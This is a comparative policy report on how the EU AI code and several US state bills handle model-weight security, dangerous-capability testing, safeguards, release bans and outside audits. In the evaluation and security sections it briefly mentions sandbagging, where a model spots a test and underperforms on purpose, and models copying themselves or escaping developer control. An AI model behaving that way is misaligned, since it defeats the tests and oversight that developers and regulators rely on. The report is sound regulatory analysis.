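In the third draft, from March 2025, the European Commission asked for "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The words "or equivalent" introduced flexibility about the level itself. The draft dropped the numerical targets but also required signatories to achieve higher goals, such as SL4 or SL5, as its detailed measures specified.

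That last requirement would have been hard to meet. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied the third draft to an imaginary developer in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*. The developer would reach SL3 before building a model that could carry out state-level cyberattacks or help novices make chemical or biological weapons, and at least SL4 before building one that could substantially automate AI research. But METR noted that the security measures for SL4 and above had been outlined by RAND but not yet developed.

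The final code dropped the levels in July 2025 and mentions the RAND report only once, as an example of guidance that a signatory can compare its protections with. But the code's definition of a non-state external threat nearly matches RAND's description of the SL3 attacker. Both describe ten professionals, with a budget of one million euros in the code and one million dollars in RAND's report. Dropping the "SL3" label therefore changed the minimum protection required against outside attackers less than it might seem.

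The code no longer names any attacker stronger than that. A signatory must include a state, or a criminal group with thirty experts and €5 million, only if it is among the "other expected threat actors". A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to claim that no government is likely to try to steal it. If the company does expect such an attempt, the final code requires it to protect against states, which the second draft only encouraged. But the company makes the first judgment about which attackers to expect, and the code doesn't specify how strong its defenses against a state must be.

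The final code weakened some of the second draft's controls and added new ones. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited outside party, whereas the final code allows a company with enough expertise to argue that it needs none. The second draft also protected unreleased "algorithmic insights", meaning technical knowledge of how to build the company's models. The final controls on storage and access mention only the weights, so the knowledge a thief would need to train a similar model may be less well protected. The final code added isolation of models to stop them from copying themselves, integrity tests of staff, and checks for tampering with training data.

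### One developer under each text

Suppose a company sells access to its best model but has not released the weights. It encrypts the stored weights to the standard in the EU code, but 300 employees can decrypt and copy them, and only 20 need to do so for their work. The company is large enough to be covered by every bill and code in this report, no downloadable model is as capable as its own, and nobody has stolen anything.

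The company would probably have been in breach of SB 1047, even if nothing had been stolen. Encryption does little against an attacker who takes over an authorized account, and the company has 300 of them. It could remove 280 without disrupting anyone's work, so it would be difficult to call its protection against an advanced persistent threat reasonable. A court would have had to decide what was reasonable.

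The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would probably have led to the same result. If the company's protocol allowed all 300 employees to copy the weights, the protections it described were probably not reasonable. If the protocol limited access to people who needed it, the company had failed to carry it out.

A company might encrypt its stored model weights but let 300 employees access them, including some who don't need to. Whether this violates SB 53 depends on the framework the company has published. If the company promised to encrypt stored weights and give research staff access to them, it is not in breach as long as all 300 are research staff. If it promised to limit access to employees who need it, it is violating the law. The amended RAISE Act will work the same way when it takes effect in January 2027.

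A company that has signed the EU code violates it by giving 300 employees access to model weights when only 20 need it. The code does not limit how many people can have access, but signatories must authorize only those who need it. The code allows equivalent measures, but these must also prevent unnecessary access, because that is one of the code's objectives.

Any fine would be for breaching the AI Act's own requirement for adequate cybersecurity. A company that never signed the code could argue that its protection is adequate by another standard, but it would still have to explain why 280 people can copy model weights they don't need.

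## Testing for dangerous capabilities before release

How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do, which a developer can learn only by testing it. Most of the bills and codes therefore address dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Testers may quiz a model about handling pathogens or have it attack a practice computer network. They may also run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

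Test results depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's full abilities, a process researchers call elicitation. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons may seem harmless until someone fine-tunes the refusals away. It may also do much better with more computing power or with tools such as a web browser. A low score after little elicitation is therefore weak evidence about what a determined criminal could do with the model.

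### SB 1047's positive safety determination

The first version of California's SB 1047, from February 2024, required developers to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for later modifications.

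A capability was hazardous if it could make certain harms significantly easier to cause than they would be without such a model. The harms included mass-casualty attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, very costly cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and equally costly damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

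A developer that made the determination was exempt from most of the bill's other duties, but had to explain the basis for it to a new state agency in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but first had to put safeguards such as weight security and a shutdown capability in place. It could not train the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model, and could make the determination then if the results supported it.

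Making the determination before training was hard because there was no model to test yet. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's general performance will improve with more computing power, but particular skills, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, are much harder to predict. As a shortcut, the bill let a developer make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) than a model that already had a determination, or than a smaller model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. This would have helped a company catching up with its competitors, but not one trying to build the most capable model in the world.

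The perjury clause attracted a lot of criticism, some of it mistaken. Perjury requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest error would not have been a crime. The bill's standard was that developers "reasonably" exclude a danger, which is less than certainty. Brookings listed both points among those that opponents had misrepresented.

A developer that made its determination honestly still faced some legal risk, because an unreasonable determination did not relieve it of the other duties. A determination was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its tests. A risk or weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so, read literally, it could have put a company at fault for missing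 a problem known only to a competitor.

Legislators soon softened the scheme. By March, according to California's Senate Judiciary Committee, a developer that made a good-faith error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The April version, in *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption in June, so a developer could no longer avoid the bill's safeguards by predicting that its model would be harmless.

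### What the final bill required

The final text, archived by AGORA, required the developer to include a testing procedure in its safety and security protocol before training a model. Before using or releasing the model, the developer also had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".

The second stage applied to internal use as well as public release. A company could run a new model to train or evaluate it, or to comply with the law, but had to complete the assessment before its staff used the model for anything else, such as writing software. Internal use matters because a model can cause harm inside a company before customers have access to it.

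The testing procedure had to cover derivatives as well as the original model, and to deal with post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, adding tools and removing safeguards. A developer therefore could not test only the version with safeguards that it planned to sell. But the procedure had to take safeguards into account "as appropriate", which left the developer some choice about how much weight to give its own filters.

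The definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a model's correct answer to a question about toxins proved little by itself. The developer needed to know what the model added beyond a search engine or textbook, which is what an uplift study tries to measure.

Finally, the bill required the developer to record the specific tests and results in enough detail for others to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep these records for as long as the model was available plus five years. The developer did not have to publish them, but an auditor would have had access, and the developer's annual statement to the attorney general had to include the outcome of the assessment.

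### The EU code's evaluation measures

SB 1047 let developers choose their own tests, provided they took reasonable care. The EU code, written by Samwald and colleagues, is much more detailed about method. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks their models might pose.

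During development, signatories run lighter evaluations, often automated, at points they choose and justify, such as when training has used a certain amount of compute. They carry out a full assessment before putting the model on the market. After release, they generally repeat it every six months for their most capable models, and sooner if something important changes.

The evaluations in a full assessment must be at least state of the art. The code's examples include question sets, uplift studies, simulations and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The code also requires open-ended testing, since a fixed set of questions can miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. Unlike a Chinese standard, it does not set a minimum number of test questions.

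Signatories to the code must elicit the model's capabilities with at least as much skill as the people likely to misuse it could. For example, if a criminal group could plausibly fine-tune the model, the testers should do so too. Signatories must also minimize the risk of sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. Testing teams should have access, as appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

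Signatories must also test how well their safeguards withstand attack. Their report to the AI Office compares the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. This is clearer than SB 1047's "as appropriate", because a regulator can see how much of the claimed safety depends on filters and refusals that someone might get around.

When a signatory to the code decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that understated the model's abilities, improvements after the tests, and safeguards that fail. The code does not specify how large the margin should be. For example, a company that considers a model too dangerous once it can complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks might set the limit at 35 percent, but it would have to justify the gap.

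The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples must be random so that a company can't show only its best examples. They help the AI Office notice problems that may not be clear from a score, such as a software fault that made the model fail. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

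### The lighter path for similar models

Like SB 1047, the code has a benchmark shortcut. A signatory can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if three conditions hold. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It must not raise any materially different risk scenario. The signatory must also know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

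The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code was published. The signatory must also know the model in detail, which rules out most competitors' closed models because a company rarely has access to their weights and internal test results.

A model on this path does not need outside evaluators, a published summary of its report or routine six-monthly updates. It still needs an assessment, whereas SB 1047's shortcut would have exempted a developer from most of its duties based on predicted benchmark scores. If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the skipped parts of the assessment.

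### The performance indicators that the code dropped

The numerical targets in the code's second draft applied to testing as well as security. The European Commission called them key performance indicators. Several were stricter for the highest tier of risk:

| Indicator | Highest risk tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Evaluations repeated every six months | 100% | 50% |
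| Engineering hours spent on elicitation, compared with the largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
| Evaluations that someone has reproduced | 50% | No target |

Other targets applied to testing in general. Three quarters of the evaluations in a model report had to have high internal and external validity, meaning that the results were accurate in the test setting and informative about the real world. Companies had to report the uncertainty of every evaluation. Larger companies would have had to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research.

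The draft also suggested testing during training after every two- to four-fold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts computing power for improvements in algorithms. If the algorithms did not change, a training run would have needed one to three tests as it grew from 10^25 to 10^26 operations.

The most demanding target was for elicitation. A company whose largest project took 100,000 hours of engineering work would have had to spend about 75,000 hours on elicitation for the most serious risks. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, judged in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that big companies could mostly comply with the most intensive requirements.

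However, the percentages counted only the evaluations that a company used in its report, so a company could meet the target by leaving out weaker ones. A company with seven state-of-the-art evaluations out of ten would have missed the 80 percent target. Leaving out two of the other three would have raised its share to 87.5 percent while giving the regulator less evidence.

In the third draft, published by the European Commission, the drafters replaced the indicators with sharper reporting commitments and told readers not to expect indicators in the final code. The final code contains a few numbers, such as the five random samples, but sets no target for the share of evaluations that must be good or the hours spent on elicitation, so the AI Office has to judge both from the reports.

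### From testing to disclosure in New York and California

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 required developers to describe a testing procedure in detail in their protocol and to implement the protocol before deployment, which included most internal use. It had no separate clause requiring them to assess a model. The testing procedure had to examine whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and whether misuse, modification, extra computing power or escape from its developer's control could increase that risk.

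The act kept SB 1047's rule on records almost unchanged. Developers had to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, and keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. An earlier New York State Senate print of the bill had also required protocols to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The passed version left out that requirement, so a vague protocol would have been easier to defend.

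SB 53 moved further toward disclosure. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law does not name any tests, specify how much elicitation they need, or set a general rule that developers must keep replicable test records.

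A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It can include them in a system card, a document that many companies already publish with a new model. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, so the public may learn nothing about their tests.

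An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their thresholds and document what they did about it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not separately require this disclosure, though an honest summary of results should still reveal that a threshold was exceeded.

Legislators also removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in September 2025. Large developers now send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

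### Requiring a test and requiring a result

Some measures require a developer only to run a test and record what happened, even if the model turns out to be dangerous, while others require the outcome to meet a standard. The positive safety determination required such an outcome. SB 1047's final assessment clause required only a test, though a separate clause banned release if the risk was unreasonable. The EU code requires signatories to judge the risk acceptable before they proceed, using criteria that they write and justify themselves. Under SB 53, a developer can report that its model crossed a danger threshold and release it anyway, if its framework allows this.

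Requiring a good result gives companies a reason to test badly, because a careless test is less likely to find a problem. Rules on elicitation are meant to counter this. A hypothetical uplift study, like one a company might report in a system card, shows the difference between careless and careful testing.

A developer recruits 60 people with no training in biology and gives them a written exercise related to biological weapons. Half use the new model with its refusals removed, and half use only the internet. Nine of the 30 people with the model pass, compared with six of the 30 without it. The developer reports no statistically significant difference in the system card.

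That summary is accurate, but the study is too small to be reassuring. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect runs from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 32, so the results are compatible with the model more than doubling the pass rate.

Under SB 53, the system card would probably be enough for this assessment, provided the developer had followed its own framework and did not present the study as proof of safety. The final SB 1047 and the June 2025 RAISE Act would also have required a record detailed enough to replicate the study, though the developer could have kept it private. The developer would have needed to run other tests too, because a biology study does not cover cyberattacks or a model acting on its own.

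The EU code would accept an uplift study, and removing the model's refusals would help meet the code's elicitation rules. But the code lists sample size and statistical power (the ability to detect a real effect) among the signs of a valid evaluation, so the AI Office could reasonably object that a group of 60 is too small. The developer would also have to supply random samples from the study and explain how its safety margin allowed for the uncertainty.

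Under the February 2024 version of SB 1047, the developer probably could not have used this study alone to certify that its finished model was safe, because the study did not reasonably exclude a hazardous capability, even though it found no clear evidence of one.

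## Safeguards on released models and the ban on unsafe release

After testing a model, a developer has to decide which safeguards the model needs and whether to release it. Bills often cover both decisions in neighboring clauses. Duties to add safeguards are meant to make a model safer on the assumption that the developer will release it, while a ban on release matters when the available safeguards aren't good enough.

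### The EU code's list of mitigations

The EU code requires signatories to put "appropriate" safety mitigations in place throughout a model's life. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eight examples:

- Filtering training data, so that the model does not learn from harmful material. The code's own example is data that might lead a model to write out reasoning that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer.
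- Monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out, for example with separate software that blocks dangerous requests.
- Changing the model's behavior, such as by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully.
- Staging access. A developer might start with vetted users, admit more people as it learns how they use the model, or hold back the weights at first.
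- Offering tools that help others reduce the risk, such as software that finds security flaws before attackers do.
- Using techniques that give strong quantitative guarantees about the model's behavior, which remain a research goal for large models.
- Making it safer for many AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to interact, for example by giving each one an identifier.
- Using other new methods, such as ways to make a model's reasoning visible or stop it from undermining its other safeguards.

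The code introduces these as "examples of safety mitigations", so none of them is compulsory. A signatory that omits staged access does not have to replace it, whereas one that omits a security control listed in the code must meet the same objective another way. The clause is therefore closer to a duty of care with examples than to a measure with permitted equivalents. A signatory's framework must still outline which mitigations it would need at each level of risk.

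To be "appropriate", mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), and they must suit the way the developer plans to release the model. This matters most for open-weight models, because output filters and refusals do little once others hold the weights. A developer that publishes the weights therefore has to rely more on filtering the training data or delaying publication.

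Signatories also recognize the value of targeted methods, which reduce biological risk without unduly limiting a model's use in medicine. A filter that blocked every question about viruses might be hard to get around, but it would also block questions from vaccine researchers.

### SB 1047's safeguards and the duty of attribution

The final text of SB 1047, archived by AGORA, required a developer to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" before using or releasing a model, to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It did not list specific safeguards. Developers would probably still have found it hard to omit refusals and output filters, because a court could have compared their practices with those of their competitors.

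An earlier version of the bill required safeguards to prevent anyone from using the model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm, and "reasonable requirements" for the developers of derivatives. The marked-up bill in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) strikes out both provisions and adds derivatives to the general duty.

The final bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a model's actions and any resulting critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to it. Few other texts include this duty. For example, if an AI agent attacked a hospital's computers, investigators might see the commands but not know which model issued them. If the developer had kept logs or given its agents identifiers, the investigators could find out whose model it was, and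 the developer could suspend the account behind the attack.

Until June 2024, the bill required developers to make harms traceable to "any user responsible" as well. The committee removed those words, which would have pushed developers to verify users' identities. That might have helped the police but would have reduced users' privacy.

The bill did not specify a technique for attribution. A developer can log what its model does on its own servers, but someone who downloads the weights can usually remove identifiers and watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output). The EU code mentions agent identifiers among its mitigations and watermarks among its methods for monitoring models after release, but it requires neither. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act do not require attribution.

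### SB 1047's ban on release

A separate clause of SB 1047 prohibited a developer from making a covered model available to the public if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. Developers did not need the state's permission to release a model, but the attorney general could challenge the decision in court.

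Before June 2024, the bill required developers to "refrain from" releasing such a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that this arguably required developers only to try their best not to release it, and changed the wording to "shall not". The same amendments removed a similar rule against starting to train a model when an unreasonable risk remained.

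Legislators also changed "can" to "will" in the final text. The June text had prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. A model might be able to help with an attack even though good filters make it unlikely that anyone will use it that way. The final wording made it easier for a developer to rely on those filters.

The August amendments also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. If a company had released a model that was too dangerous but had not yet caused harm, the state might have had to seek an injunction instead. California courts grant injunctions only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, according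 to Calvin.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The first version of SB 1047 let developers avoid most of its duties if they could "reasonably exclude" hazardous capabilities. By June 2024, the main standard was "reasonable assurance", which the bill defined only as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty". A developer's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

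Reasonable assurance depends on how confident a developer is in the result, while reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. A developer that runs the best tests available and fixes every weakness it finds has probably taken reasonable care. But if it still can't tell whether its model would help a skilled attacker, it might not be able to give reasonable assurance.

*California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described the change as a relaxation. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers could not foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Reasonable care means the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

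The final text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol;
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risks.

These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not have defended itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. The June version included a similar list, but for use in model jury instructions.

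The ban on release contained the phrase "unreasonable risk" both before and after August. A developer that had tested its model very carefully could still have been barred from releasing it because of the results.

### New York's ban and its repeal

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban. The 2026 chapter amendment replaced it with a framework topic. The table compares the passed text, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the replacement, from the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

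| Subject | June 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Developers must "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The framework must describe "applying mitigations to address the potential for catastrophic risks", based on the developer's assessments |
| Release | A large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model" if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | The framework must describe "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" or to make heavy use of a model inside the company |
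| Meaning of "deploy" | Includes the developer's own use, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance | Covers only making the model available to others |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Under the new text, a developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before release, but the law does not require it to withhold the model if the review shows they are inadequate. A developer can write such a rule into its own framework and would then have to follow it. The old text also let the attorney general seek an injunction, so a court could have stopped a release, but the new section on violations provides only for civil penalties.

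When Governor Hochul signed the original act, she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

The ban may also have seemed stricter than it was. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed it under "strict liability", which usually means liability without fault. The label is partly right, because a developer could have violated the ban despite taking great care. But the act did not make a developer liable for every disaster involving its model, because a court would first have had to find that the risk of deploying the model was unreasonable. Courts ask a similar question in negligence cases.

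### Risk limits that the developer writes itself

The EU code has a similar restriction, though it isn't worded as a ban. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The important difference is that each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

For each risk, the signatory defines tiers according to what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The signatory must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method is good enough. It may use other criteria when tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that every signatory must assess.

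The signatory applies these criteria with a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable, or can be foreseen to become unacceptable soon, the signatory must take appropriate measures before it proceeds. It must withhold the model, restrict access to it, or withdraw it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards and reassess the risks.

The signatory's report to the AI Office must justify the decision to proceed and state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that justification. For example, a company that relies on a filter to block questions about weapons might state that it would reconsider if attackers found a reliable way around the filter.

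This system gives a company a clearer limit than "unreasonable risk" because the company chooses the limit itself, but that also gives it a reason to choose a lenient one. The duty to justify the criteria counters that incentive. This duty is the main difference from SB 53, which requires a developer to describe its thresholds but not to show that they keep the risk acceptable. Signatories also recognize the role of the precautionary principle where the evidence is too weak for a complete assessment, which would make it harder for them to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety.

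### A model that gives modest help with a biological weapon

A hypothetical case shows how much these standards depend on their details. A large company covered by all of these texts has a new model with refusals and filters that skilled users can sometimes bypass. In a large, careful study, people with basic training in biology attempt tasks related to producing a dangerous pathogen. They complete 20 percent of the tasks using only the internet and 26 percent using the new model with its safeguards removed. People using a rival's similar model, released three months ago, complete 25 percent.

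People therefore do six percentage points better with the new model than with the internet, but only one point better than with the rival's model. The company would like regulators to use the comparison with the rival's model.

There is a reasonable argument for measuring a new model's risk against that of models already released. Holding back a model that gives attackers almost nothing new would do little for safety and would deny the public its benefits. But if every company could use the latest release as its baseline, ten releases could each add one point of risk, for a total of ten, without any single company creating an unreasonable risk.

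SB 1047 dealt with this partly through its definition of harm, which in early versions covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The rival's model would probably not have helped the company under that test, but the company could have argued that six points was not significant. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped the test in June because it excluded too much. The committee gave the example of a robot that goes on a stabbing spree, which the bill might not have covered because the robot's creator could have used a knife instead.

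The final bill instead excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". If the rival's model was a covered model, its answers would not have counted as such a source. The company could still have argued that its own model did not "materially enable" an attack. Calvin wrote that a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could have built a dangerous model just as easily without the developer's help. A court might have extended this reasoning to an attacker who could have used the rival's model. The company could probably have released its model if its safeguards were strong, but relying on the rival's release alone would have been risky.

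The June 2025 RAISE Act would have been more lenient toward the company. When another person inflicted the harm, the act counted it only if the developer's activities were "a substantial factor", the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A biological attack is not a probable consequence of releasing a model that adds six points, so the ban would probably not have applied. An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill had required only that the developer make the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

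The 2026 amendment removed the strict conditions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. New York's definition of catastrophic risk now covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to mass harm. For weapons, the definition requires "expert-level assistance", which this model may not provide. As in SB 1047, a rival model's answers do not count as public information, because the source must be something "other than a foundation model". But the ban on unsafe release is gone, so the broader definition affects only what the company must assess and report. The company can release the model if its own framework allows it.

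Under the EU code, the result depends on the risk tiers the company sets. Suppose the company considers the risk unacceptable once a model adds ten points to what people can do with the internet, and sets a safety margin of three points. The limit is then seven points, and the model passes. If the company had set the tier at eight points with the same margin, the limit would be five, and the company would have to strengthen its safeguards and reassess the risk before release.

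The code's measure on risk acceptance does not settle whether the company could use the rival's model as its baseline. But signatories must show that both the overall systemic risk and each separate risk are acceptable. The AI Office could object that a test based only on the latest release does not show this.

### Whether "unreasonable" is too vague to obey

The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 1047 made developers liable for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models". IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that the AI Alliance raised a similar objection to the RAISE Act, arguing that developers cannot foresee every harm and would probably keep advanced models out of New York. The invented case partly supports the objection, since two competent lawyers could disagree about whether six percentage points is an unreasonable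 risk.

Supporters can reply that negligence law has long used such words. Doctors and carmakers must take reasonable care even though no law lists every precaution, and nobody expects them to foresee every accident. SB 1047 also left existing law in place, so people could sue an AI company for negligence with or without the bill. The bill would have added state enforcement and duties that applied before anyone was hurt.

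This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can obey such a standard, but it is weaker for rare disasters. A well-known test for negligence, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a biological attack would cause $100 billion in damage, and a better filter would cost $5 million. If the filter reduces the chance of an attack by one in a thousand, it prevents an expected $100 million in damage, and a reasonable company would pay for it. If it reduces the chance by one in a million, it prevents an expected $100,000, which is less than the filter costs.

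Carmakers can use accident records to estimate the probability of harm, and past court decisions give them some idea of what a judge will expect. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. They would also have to decide whether a release was lawful before knowing whether it would cause harm.

SB 1047 required a state agency to issue yearly guidance, which could have made the standard clearer, but the blogger thezvi noted in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers did not have to follow it. Before the June amendments, the bill required developers to implement all "covered guidance", which would have reduced the uncertainty but given officials and standards bodies much more control over how companies worked.

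The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a ban on unreasonably risky releases gives the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group also wants federal agencies to have the power to turn good industry practices into binding standards. Developers would then know better what "reasonable" meant but have less freedom to choose their own safeguards.

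## Outside audits and independent evaluators

A developer that writes its own safety plan and runs its own tests also judges whether the results are good enough, and its interest in selling the product may bias that judgment. Most frontier AI laws and codes therefore mention outside reviewers, though few require a developer to hire any.

### Auditors, evaluators and monitors

An auditor checks whether a company did what the law or its own plan requires, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. An evaluator tests the model itself. A monitor works inside the company for months or years and watches decisions as people make them.

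Suppose a company's plan promises two weeks of testing for hacking ability before each release. An auditor can check the records and find that the last round of testing took only four days. An evaluator can run new hacking tasks and find that the model is better at them than the company thought. A monitor might learn that managers cut the testing short to meet a launch date, and could object before the launch.

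An auditor may give a good report to a company that followed a weak plan and built a dangerous model. An evaluator may see the model for only a few weeks and learn little about how the company behaves the rest of the year. A monitor sees the most but needs the deepest access, and may come to share the views of the company's staff.

State legislators have focused on auditors, while the EU code focuses on evaluators. Outside evaluators who work inside companies appear only in 2026 proposals in California and Congress.

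### The audit clause in California and New York

The final text of SB 1047, archived by AGORA, required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026 and to publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit covered compliance with "the requirements of this section", which included most of the bill's duties, such as weight security, shutdown, testing and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The auditor would therefore arguably have had to judge whether a company should have released its model.

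New York's RAISE Act lost its audit requirement before it lost its other strict provisions. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, wrote in a memo that AI labs needed to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. As introduced, the bill required large developers to hire auditors to verify their compliance, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An amendment removed this requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, so it was already gone when Governor Hochul later rewrote the bill.

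The expert group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto recommended third-party assessments. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require annual audits of whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give what the committee called a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. By September, legislators had removed the requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee.

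California now requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. When it releases a model, it must also summarize how much third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can meet this second requirement by saying so.

The July version would have required developers to publish more about any outside assessment than the enacted law does, including how much access the assessors had before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company placed on their work or on what they could disclose. Testing a model for three days while it refuses dangerous requests is a much weaker test than a month with the refusals removed, but under the enacted law a developer might summarize both as third-party testing.

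### The Illinois audit

Illinois has enacted the outside audit requirement that California and New York dropped. Its bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the main addition to the California and New York approach, in which developers largely report on their own compliance.

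The table compares the Illinois clause, as enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, with the one in SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later |
| What the auditor checks | Security, shutdown, testing, safeguards, the release ban and the safety protocol | The published framework, reports on new models, summaries of internal-use assessments, and the ban on false statements about risk |
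| Independence | An "independent audit" that follows state regulations | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results |
| What the state can see | The full report, on request | The report with redactions |
| Duty on the auditor | Not to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in the report | To follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |

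Both audits check compliance with one section of the law, but the Illinois section contains far fewer safety standards. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer published a framework on the required topics and then followed it, and does not have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The audit clause does not cover the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the act's obligations in general.

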